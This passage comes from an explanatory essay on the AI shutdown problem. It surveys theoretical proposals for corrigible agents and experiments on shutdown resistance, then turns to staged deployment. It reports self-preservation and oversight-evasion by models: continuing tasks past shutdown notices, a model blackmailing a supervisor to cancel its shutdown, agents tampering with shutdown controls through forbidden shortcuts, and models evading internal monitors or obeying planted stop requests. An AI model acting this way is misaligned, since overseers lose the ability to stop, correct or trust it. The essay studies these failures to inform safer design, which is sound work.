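In the earlier example, finishing the task was worth 10 and an orderly shutdown 12, so *f* is −2. The agent now expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed, so giving up 1 to prevent or cause a press would only lower its score. After a press, *f* is a constant, so the agent still does whatever scores best under *U*ₛ, which is to shut down properly.

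Soares and colleagues found two ways in which this fails. In one, an agent earns 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it can also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score given no press is 10. The correction raises the score after a press to 10 as well, so the agent expects 10 overall and builds the arm. A trading agent with the same flaw might take wild risks and arrange its own shutdown after every loss, because its score would never show a loss.

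The other failure concerns systems that the agent creates. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines halt safely when the agent is shut down, but doing so would cause a short delay. Even if *U*ₛ heavily penalises machines that keep running, the correction cancels the penalty, so the agent would not accept even the shortest delay to make them halt.

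Soares and colleagues think a different kind of causal reasoning might solve the coin problem. The machinery problem looks harder, because it follows from the compensation itself. Armstrong's version avoids that failure but makes the agent act as if it held false beliefs, so it takes bad gambles. They also expect little from adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, which they compare to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. An agent that still gains from deceiving people would look for a kind of deception that the penalty does not cover.

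The method also assumes that somebody can define the safe state in order to write *U*ₛ. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building when it is ordered to shut down, stopping its machines immediately might endanger people nearby, while taking the building down could require parts of the agent to run for days. Soares and colleagues presented their work as a simplified model for understanding incentives and did not expect anyone to install it in a real agent. The machinery example is probably their most useful result for developers, who can test whether stopping an agent also stops the programs and agents it has started.

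### Preferences with deliberate gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2024 that the difficulty goes beyond any particular scoring formula. His main theorem, as Thorstad sets it out, concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. It rests on six assumptions, including that the agent has consistent preferences, plans by predicting its own later choices, and cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one to what it expects after one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the reverse. A second theorem, as Benavoli and colleagues summarise it, is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

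Thorstad objects that the first theorem omits the shutdown request. A dog may prefer to eat what it has found in the street and still drop it when its owner says so. A shutdown request is evidence that something may be badly wrong, and an agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it ignored them. Such an agent would violate Thornley's assumption about tampering. Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train an aversion to tampering by hand. Thorstad answers that such training would be necessary only if the agent were otherwise disposed to ignore people. Part of Thorstad's case relies on the agent treating the request as evidence, as in the off-switch game, so the case is weaker for an agent that is confidently wrong.

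Thornley's own solution is to drop the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains why. Suppose the office agent could have a day with 10 paid invoices, a day with 20, or a day cut short by a shutdown at noon. It should work to reach 20 invoices instead of 10, but it should not spend anything to swap either full day for the shortened one, or the reverse. It can't value the shortened day exactly as much as each full day, because then it would have to value 10 invoices as much as 20. The only consistent description is that it has no preference between a full day and the shortened one, even when one of them improves slightly. Economists call such preferences incomplete.

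Thornley would therefore train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Under a further principle, called timestep dominance, an agent never accepts a lower reward for any given shutdown time merely to change when shutdown is likely to happen. Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 1 in the first period and, if it is still running, 2 in the second. Blocking the off switch would take up the whole first period but raise the chance of reaching the second from 10 to 90 percent.

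| | If shutdown comes after period 1 | If it comes after period 2 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 1 | 3 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Block the switch | 0 | 2 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |

An ordinary agent compares the averages and blocks the switch. Thornley's agent compares the options column by column and leaves the switch alone, because that is better in both columns.

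A subtler worry, called trammelling, is that the gaps in the agent's preferences may close. An agent with no preference between a shortened day and a full one might sometimes swap a 10-invoice day for a shortened day, and at other times swap a shortened day for a 20-invoice day. With the right mixture, the overall chance of shutdown stays the same and the agent pays more invoices. But the agent is now deciding which days end early, a decision the off switch is meant to leave to people. Thornley replies that trammelling can turn a missing preference into a preference but cannot reverse one the agent already has. Resisting shutdown uses up time or other resources, so timestep dominance already counts against it. This is a good answer unless the agent could evade a stop as a by-product of ordinary work, using no extra time or resources, which the principle would not rule out.

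Researchers have trained agents in this way. As Thorstad recounts, Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) used gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves between squares to collect coins and can press a button that changes the length of the game. Their reward function pays less for repeatedly choosing the same length. They scored agents on usefulness, meaning the share of the available coins collected given the length of the game, and on neutrality, which is

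−Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*),

where Pr(*l*) is the probability that the agent brings about a game of length *l*. With two possible lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures.

Thorstad argues that this neutrality makes an agent give up a lot of reward. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 10. An ordinary agent chooses the long game and collects 10. A neutral agent chooses each game half the time and collects 5.5 on average, yet it gets a perfect score for usefulness because it collects every coin available in whichever game it plays. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The loss occurs on tasks where the agent controls how long it runs, so a company could avoid much of it by setting the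 length of each task. Even so, training an agent to choose neutrally between two game lengths is much easier to do and to check than training an office agent to leave alone every control that might stop it.

### Ranking the stop command above everything else

Benavoli and colleagues keep the score but rank its parts. They require that the agent never block a shutdown that a person has ordered, never cause one that nobody has ordered, and value its tasks independently of shutdown. An ordinary score can meet these requirements if it adds the value of the tasks to a bonus for obeying. The value of being off must also depend on what the person has just said, so that being off earns the bonus after a stop command and being on earns it otherwise.

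A fixed bonus for obeying a shutdown command fails when enough tasks remain. If the bonus is 100 and each remaining task is worth 30, the agent obeys with three tasks left, because 90 is less than 100, but blocks the shutdown with four left, because 120 is more. The bonus would have to grow with the number of tasks, without limit. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 30 equals infinity plus 60, so a good job and a bad one would have the same value to the agent.

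The proposed solution is a lexicographic score, which works like alphabetical order. The agent first compares options by whether they obey the command, and considers the value of the tasks only to break a tie. Obeying with no tasks done, (1, 0), ranks above disobeying with a million points of work, (0, 1,000,000). Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because no number of gains in task value can add up to a gain in obedience.

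Learning the top rank from examples is risky. If the training data do not record whether the person had ordered a shutdown, a model learns to prefer whichever outcome was more common, and will then try to cause or prevent shutdowns regardless of what the person ordered. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building in the top rank and learning only the value of the tasks.

Absolute priorities cause trouble when outcomes are uncertain. A strict ban on killing would stop an agent from driving, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues reply that a stop command is clearer than a moral rule, and that people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a qualified pilot on board when an autopilot switches off. This reply addresses unclear commands but does not solve the problem of small probabilities. If the office agent has a one-in-a-million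 chance of missing a stop command and can lower it by checking its connection again, a strict ranking of expected scores makes it keep checking instead of paying invoices. Soares and colleagues had warned of an agent that spends valuable resources repeatedly verifying that it can shut down. A developer could have the agent ignore differences below some threshold, but many small increases in risk might then add up to a large one.

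*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a longer ranking that puts obeying commands, keeping the switch accessible and telling the truth above the ordinary task. It proves that an agent that exactly maximises a score based on this ranking is corrigible over a single step. It also proves that corrigibility and overall benefit to people are logically independent, so an agent that would obey any stop command can still do great harm if nobody gives one.

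Both proofs apply only to agents that follow the ranking, and current training does not guarantee that an agent will. Benavoli and colleagues leave the implementation of their scores to future work. A developer can easily instruct a language model to put stop commands first, but the instruction is only part of the model's input, and the model does not necessarily treat it as an absolute priority.

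### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer proposes making the system's own shutdown its main goal, with useful work as second-best. A system too weak to reach its off switch does the work instead, while one strong enough to be dangerous can reach the switch and turns itself off. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, among others, had proposed similar ideas earlier.

To arrange this, Conitzer places the system inside two sandboxes. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weaker, so that any worrying ability is enough to escape it, and a simple, fast shutdown button sits just outside. Developers might, for example, set up a public web page that shuts the system down when the system visits it. If the system gained unrestricted internet access, opening that page would be the quickest way to achieve its main goal. If the worrying ability is manipulating people, developers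 could set puzzles about what people think and feel, since solving these should be easier than manipulating real people.

Conitzer sketches a proof that developers would never create a dangerous system under this scheme, provided that for every dangerous level of ability there is a lower level at which four things hold:

1. A system at that level or above can escape from the inner sandbox.
2. Developers will test some system between that level and the dangerous one before they try anything stronger.
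3. That system will escape and press the button immediately.
4. The developers will then stop building stronger systems.

If all four assumptions hold, an earlier system will shut itself down and development will stop before the dangerous one exists. Conitzer regards the assumptions as strong and lists them mainly to show how hard it is to make the scheme foolproof. The first requires developers to foresee every dangerous ability, and the second fails if ability rises suddenly.

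The third brings back the earlier problem of a system that seeks its own shutdown. A system that cannot reach the button might threaten people until they press it, or start other powerful systems to make sure that it stays off. Conitzer proposes making a harmless route to shutdown easier than any harmful one and telling the system that the harmless route is preferred. This helps only if the system has the goal its developers intended. A language model that has learned in training to complete every objective might delay its shutdown until it had finished the secondary task, and change a great deal in the world along the way.

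Conitzer reports no experiment and grants that a language model in a straightforward version of the scheme might waste all its time looking for a way out. A well-designed system should soon give up and return to its work. But a company might come to depend on a system that works well for years before it reaches the button.

The fourth assumption is that the developers will not simply strengthen the inner sandbox and restart a system that has switched itself off. A company will be tempted to do this with its product, but doing so removes the protection just when it has proved necessary. Conitzer would accept a restart only after the developers had studied what happened and learned something that justified continuing.

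## What experiments show about resistance to shutdown

In theory, an agent may resist shutdown simply because it cannot finish its task once it is off. Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments to test how often current models do this, usually by giving a language model an ordinary task and interrupting it partway through.

### A shutdown notice in the middle of a task

The largest of the early studies is *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research. They ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. As Thorstad recounts, each model had to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, the model received a notice that using the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still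 managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

The models in these runs had no instruction to accept a shutdown. When the researchers added one to the user's message, resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent when the researchers explained that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished, and to 2 percent only when they gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

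Perez also reports that models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer writes, than when it was in the user's message. That is awkward for companies, because the system prompt is the natural place for a rule that should apply to every task. Across all the variations, some models interfered in up to 97 percent of runs.

### The dispute over what it means

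In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda argue that the models had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to let themselves be shut down, without a clear ranking. They rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times:

| Version of the test | Runs in which the model accepted shutdown at once |
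|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown notice may appear and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7 percent is not comparable with Palisade's figures, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate acceptance as a failure, including harmless steps such as submitting answers early. The last two rows are the most informative. If the model had a strong drive to survive, the threat of replacement and a shutdown after the task should each have brought back some resistance, but neither did. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clearer instructions, in tests of 500 runs.

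The model's written reasoning was further evidence that unclear instructions caused the resistance. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it had to complete its task or at least save its progress. In most of those runs, it also wrote that the notice might be part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the experiment is better evidence of accidents caused by unclear instructions than of models pursuing their own agenda. They do not claim that their wording would work in other settings.

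Palisade's researchers reply that they never claimed to have found a survival drive. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* says the models resisted in order to keep pursuing their goals, and attributes this to training methods that seem to make models "go hard" at tasks. The researchers also note that their clarified instructions did not remove the resistance in every model. Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its version of the test and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's own.

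The two teams largely agree on the cause, but how worrying it is remains in dispute. One reader of the Google DeepMind post objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly what the theory predicts, and that developers cannot write an explicit instruction against every harmful shortcut. Nanda answered that the test shows reasoning about one task and adds little evidence for a general tendency to try to stay switched on.

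Even on Nanda's reading, the behavior is a problem for a failsafe, because an operator who has to stop an agent at short notice will not have tested the wording extensively beforehand. The remedy does depend on the cause, since a clear rule, tested in advance, can fix an ambiguity, whereas a general tendency could reappear in a situation that the rule does not mention.

Thorstad gives further good reasons not to treat the result as a forecast of catastrophe. The study used a single task, continuing it harmed nobody, and most of the resistance that remained despite a clear instruction came from Grok 4. A company whose agent runs on Grok 4 still has reason for concern.

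### From a staged dilemma to ordinary work

*Agentic Misalignment* (Aengus Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports a test set in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, as Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 could read emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

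This shows that a model can act against a person to prevent its own shutdown without anyone suggesting it. It provides almost no evidence of how often that would happen in a real office, where an agent seldom learns about its shutdown and a secret it could use to prevent it at about the same time. Palisade Research says that current behavioural research mostly produces existence proofs, and Perez likewise reads the shutdown experiments as evidence of what is possible rather than what is common. Estimating the frequency requires scenarios closer to ordinary work.

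In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 21 models in workplace scenarios they had generated. Nobody in the scenarios asked for anything harmful, and the agent always had a safe alternative. When a scenario involved a threat of shutdown or new restrictions, the agents took a harmful action 15.8 percent of the time, compared with an average of 20.9 percent across all the motives tested.

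The 15.8 percent is the share of cases in which another language model judged that the agent had taken the specific harmful action the scenario was designed to tempt it into, such as deceiving someone or leaking data. It is not the share of agents that resisted shutdown, because an agent that leaked patient records under pressure would count even if it never interfered with its off switch. Blackmail, as in the example of the fictional supervisor, occurred in only 0.3 percent of cases.

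*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. It based nearly all its results on the recorded state of the computer instead of a model's opinion. Two of the tasks tempted the agent to tamper with shutdown controls. In one, the agent had to save a model's training run before a cost-control program ended the run. In the other, it had to submit analyses before administrators retired the machine it was working on.

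Across all seven tasks, agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Making the official procedure impossible to complete raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210, but describing the task as critical made no difference. Most of the agents that took a shortcut had tried the official procedure first.

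The remedy may be simple. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models on the three worst tasks, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. This fell to 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck, and reminding them of the policy worked equally well. A company that wants its agent to accept an early stop should therefore give the agent a permitted way to hand in unfinished work.

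### Stop requests to more recent models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., October 2026) tested seven newer models. The researchers took records of 150 coding tasks, cut each one off at ten points, inserted each of six stop requests at every point, and collected the model's next response, for a total of 63,000 tests. Before answering, a model could ask the surrounding program to check a digital signature, which would prove the request came from the authorised operator.

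The models failed to stop in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. In recorded sessions of real developers, they failed to stop 1.4 percent of the time. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3 percent in any of the three settings. Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with published weights, failed to stop in 0.9 percent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 11.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 6.1 percent in the recorded sessions.

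If a company's failsafe is to ask the agent to stop, these rates are rough estimates of its probability of failure on demand. Qwen's 11.7 percent is slightly worse than the one failure in ten that HSE assumes for a human operator answering an alarm. The estimate could be too high, because the model normally had only one chance to respond and a second request might have worked. It could also be too low, because the models had no opportunity to tamper with the stop mechanism and, as Biyani and colleagues note, an agent that talked its operator out of ever sending the request would get a perfect score.

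Models failed for different reasons. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that included an order to stop as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Qwen often called the request to stop suspicious but seldom checked its signature. But in the developers' sessions, 61 percent of failures came after the program had confirmed that the request was genuine.

Only 17 percent of the failures on SWE-bench and 29 percent of those on Terminal-Bench involved an explicit refusal or a request for delay. In most of the rest, the model just issued its next command. A monitor that looks for refusals would miss these cases, so an operator has to check that the activity has ended.

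Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models rate how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts scored about 0.95 or higher out of 1. The developers' sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use, so the 1.4 percent from those sessions is probably the better guide to ordinary coding work. That figure covers only coding, and the models under test may notice different clues than the raters did.

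### Stopping for the wrong person

The agent that shut itself down for a stranger posing as its owner failed in the opposite way. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the case, which comes from a two-week exercise in which twenty researchers tried to break agents that had email, chat and file access. The agent had already refused the impostor once, in a channel where it could see that the name had changed on the same account. In a new private channel it had no record of that exchange, and it accepted the name. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so this case too shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it does.

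In another case, an outsider got the same agent to adopt a set of rules that the outsider could edit. Following those rules, the agent tried to persuade other agents to shut down. A request from a colleague's agent may therefore come from someone who has misled that agent.

Biyani and colleagues measured both kinds of failure on Terminal-Bench. For the last column, they hid a stop request in files or search results that the agent read while working. The agent was supposed to ignore this request.

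| Model | Failed to stop for a genuine request, with signature check | Failed to stop, without signature check | Stopped for a planted request, without signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
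| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Without a way to check who sent a request, a model that readily obeys its operator also tends to obey strangers. Claude Fable 5 stopped every time when it could check the sender. It looks resistant in the second column, but an agent that cannot tell an operator from an impostor has some reason to carry on. Thirty-two planted requests per model are too few to give precise rates, but the gap between 26 and 0 is too large to be chance.

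Shapira and colleagues conclude that an agent that relies on a displayed name remains vulnerable to this kind of attack, and that identity must be verified through cryptography or several independent proofs. The signature check meets that requirement, but it still depends on the model to run it and follow the result. Perez's proposal would remove that dependence by having separate software carry out the stop.

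Some commands need more proof than others. A wrongful pause usually wastes only some time, so a company can let many people order one. It can still require signatures from two named people for deleting an agent's memory, which the stranger managed to do.

### Whether acceptance carries over to new situations

A developer can train a model on stop requests until it accepts all of them, but the request that matters will probably arrive in a situation that the training did not include. Qwen stopped in more than 99 percent of the SWE-bench tests and 88 percent of the Terminal-Bench tests, which shows how much compliance can depend on the setting. Its training may not have covered such requests, so the difference is not evidence about any particular training method.

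Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied the methods more directly in older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

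If the same is true of stop commands, training a model on hundreds of interrupted maths tasks may stop it from resisting shutdown in the maths test but change little in other situations. Teaching the model the reasons for accepting a stop looks more promising, but the evidence for this comes from ethical dilemmas and may not hold for stop commands.

Adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs, instead of retraining it, has achieved little so far. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, tried this on a very small model that chose between accepting a simulated shutdown and carrying on. The method changed the model's answer in two of 96 shutdown scenarios of kinds not used to develop it, and in each of the two only when the options appeared in one of two orders.

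A fair test of training therefore has to use whole types of situation that were left out of the training, not just new examples of familiar ones. If a developer trains the office agent to accept interruptions while it answers email, the test should interrupt it during a payroll run, with different wording and a task it cannot finish in time. A good result there would be much better evidence than another thousand successful stops while it answers email.

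## Staged deployment, rollback and control of later learning

Before release, a developer can test an agent in only a fraction of the situations it will meet. In a staged deployment, the developer releases the system to progressively larger groups of users and checks it before each expansion, so the developer can learn from real use while few people depend on the system. O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons why some dangers appear only in use. A model may interact badly with software it was never tested with, people may find a misuse nobody predicted, and some harms take months to build up. A model may also recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

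### From internal use to general release

A cautious developer would go through five stages, with a different question to answer before each widening.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What to measure before going further | Who should be able to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff and its own agents | Whether the model stays within its task and permissions, and what share of planted faults the monitors catch | The security team, and a safety team that does not report to the head of the product |
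| Outside testers | Evaluators and hired attackers | What harm the model could help with, and how much work it takes to defeat the safeguards | The same teams, after reading the testers' own report |
| Trusted users | Vetted organisations | Failures in real work, including those that users noticed and monitors missed | The same teams, and each organisation for its own systems |
| Limited release | A small random share of ordinary users | Failure and false-alarm rates next to those of the current version, and how long a rollback takes | The engineer on duty, without asking anyone |
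| General release | Everyone | Rare failures, misuse, and changes in how people use the model | The engineer on duty, and in some cases a government |

Developers should also check a model before the first stage of deployment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, which the company added for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI also ran Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A simulation like this produces a lot of evidence without putting anyone's files at risk, but the ratio shows only that the new model is better than the old one. If the old model misbehaved in one task in a thousand, the new one would still do so in about one in two thousand.

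A company's top leaders usually hold most of the power to refuse a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a release requires, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The people who decide are therefore also responsible for revenue. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Governments can also refuse a release informally. Perez recounts that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the US government's request, under protest, although the request was based only on voluntary agreements.

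The Norwegian railway signal that turns green only if two controllers both request it would be a good model for these decisions. A release would need the agreement of both the product team and the safety team, and either could stop it alone.

### What a clean stage proves

Suppose a limited release runs for *n* sessions without a failure. If each session fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

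(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If the true failure rate were higher than about three divided by the number of independent trials in a stage, a stage with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 10,000 sessions without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 failures a day at 100 million sessions a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test has not shown that. To support a claim of no more than one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million clean sessions, which is three full days of traffic from all users.

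The same formula helps to decide how fast to widen. If *n* sessions were clean and the next stage has *m*, the bound allows about

3*m* / *n*

failures in the next stage. Widening tenfold risks about 30 failures, and widening a hundredfold risks 300. A developer that can accept 30 minor errors at each step could go from 10,000 sessions to 100 million in four steps, provided that each stage is clean. If a failure appears and the developer retrains the model to fix it, the count strictly starts again, because the earlier sessions tested a different version. And if a single failure would be a disaster, no rate of widening is slow enough, since even a next stage of the same size could contain three. The developer then needs a different kind of protection, such as a guard that makes the disaster impossible whatever the model does.

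Two assumptions make the bound look better than it is. The first is that somebody noticed every failure. If monitors and users catch a share *r* of failures, the bound becomes 3/(*rn*), so catching half doubles it to 6 in 10,000. This matters more as models become harder to monitor. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. A clean record for Astra may therefore be weaker evidence of safety than an equally long one for its predecessor.

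The bound also assumes that the sessions are independent. If 100 customers run 100 sessions each, and a failure depends mainly on how a customer has set up the agent, the developer has closer to 100 independent trials than 10,000, and the upper bound is about 3 percent.

### Why later users differ from early ones

Even a correct bound applies only to users like those in the test. Trusted users tend to be experts who know that the model is new, check its work and report what goes wrong. Later users include children, people in distress, companies that connect the model to twenty-year-old software, and attackers. Suppose that trusted users never attack the model, but one session in 10,000 in general use is an attack. A million sessions with trusted users, all without failures, would show nothing about how the model responds to attacks. If the first day of general release had 100 million sessions,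 10,000 of them would be attacks.

Giving the limited release to a random share of ordinary users removes much of this difference, though an attacker can still wait until everyone has access. A limited release also cannot reveal problems that arise only at large scale, such as the backlog that formed when Waymo's cars all sent requests for help at once.

A stage can also be too short to reveal some faults. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A stage that lasts a few days can reveal a crash or a flood of wrong refusals, but is unlikely to reveal a fault that develops over weeks of use. However, Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that businesses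 got the model first so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems. This gives defenders a head start, which is useful even if the developer learns nothing from the stage.

### One model, two releases

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text, so it first published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger ones in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could delay the next stage, but it could not undo a release because it had published the weights each time.

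A company that keeps the weights on its own servers has more options, such as giving different people different versions of one model. In April 2026, Anthropic let only a limited group of cyber defenders and critical software providers use Claude Mythos Preview. On June 9, it released one model in two versions. The same group got Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, and the public got Claude Fable 5, which runs behind classifiers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this kind.

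The split let defenders use abilities that would be dangerous in public hands. But the partners' experience since April was evidence only about the model, not about Fable 5's new classifiers, which the partners did not need to get past. Anthropic tested the classifiers separately. In its bug bounty, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

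If each of those hours counts as an independent trial, the rule of three still allows about one success in every 333 hours of similar effort. At that rate, a thousand people who each tried for an hour after the launch would be expected to find three. This is only a rough guide, because the real search was not random, but it shows how quickly the public can outdo a large testing programme. Three days after the launch, the government ordered the restriction that led Anthropic to withdraw both models. It acted because of a bypass that the company described as narrow, which a gate that tests only for universal jailbreaks would let through.

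Anthropic made the classifiers strict so that it could release the model sooner. The classifiers sent some harmless requests, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In early data, they diverted requests in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Starting strict and loosening later is the safer order, because answering a dangerous question may help an attacker, which is worse than giving a user a somewhat weaker answer to a harmless one. The company also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, which lets it look for attacks spread over many requests.

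Fable 5 became available everywhere on the first day of its general release, with no gradual widening. Anthropic planned to change which subscriptions included it over the following weeks, but only because it was unsure whether it had enough computing capacity.

### A model that did not pass

On September 28, 2026, less than four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the successor it had planned for October, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the company had expected large improvements, especially on tasks without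 human help.

That combination makes the refusal easier to understand, because an agent that exceeds its instructions does more damage when nobody is watching each step. The case also shows that a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra better aligned than its predecessor, but the next model, which had nearly the same name, fell short.

A company's decision to withhold a model is good evidence that it can refuse a valuable release while its rivals are launching theirs. The decision cannot show whether the company's release standard is set at the right level, because outsiders don't see the models that narrowly passed or the results behind the decision.

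### Internal use has its own risks

Shelving a model keeps it away from customers, but the developer still has the weights and can run them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to reserve future models for internal use.

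There is a reasonable case for that, because a model used inside the company has no anonymous users, far fewer people can misuse it, and the developer can watch everything it does. In the earlier formula for expected harm, *N* × *p* × *L*, internal use reduces *N*, the number of dangerous situations.

But it can raise the harm from each one, *L*. An internal agent may work close to the model's own weights, the training software and the monitors meant to catch it. Staff may test it with its safeguards switched off, and outsiders are less likely to notice a failure. The deletion of computing jobs at Anthropic was an internal accident, and Mills notes that unreleased models were behind the attack on Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

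Internal use therefore needs gates as strict as those for a public release, starting during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened their isolation and monitoring. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

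The new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing when in doubt is the right default, but an agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in the hour these two steps allow. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and a company racing its competitors will be tempted to cut that expense.

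Keeping a model internal also means skipping the later stages of testing. Outsiders cannot find faults that the developer overlooked, and software companies cannot use the model to fix their products before the developer's rivals build a similar one. An internal-only policy would be more convincing if independent evaluators had the same access as the staff.

### The GPT-4o rollback

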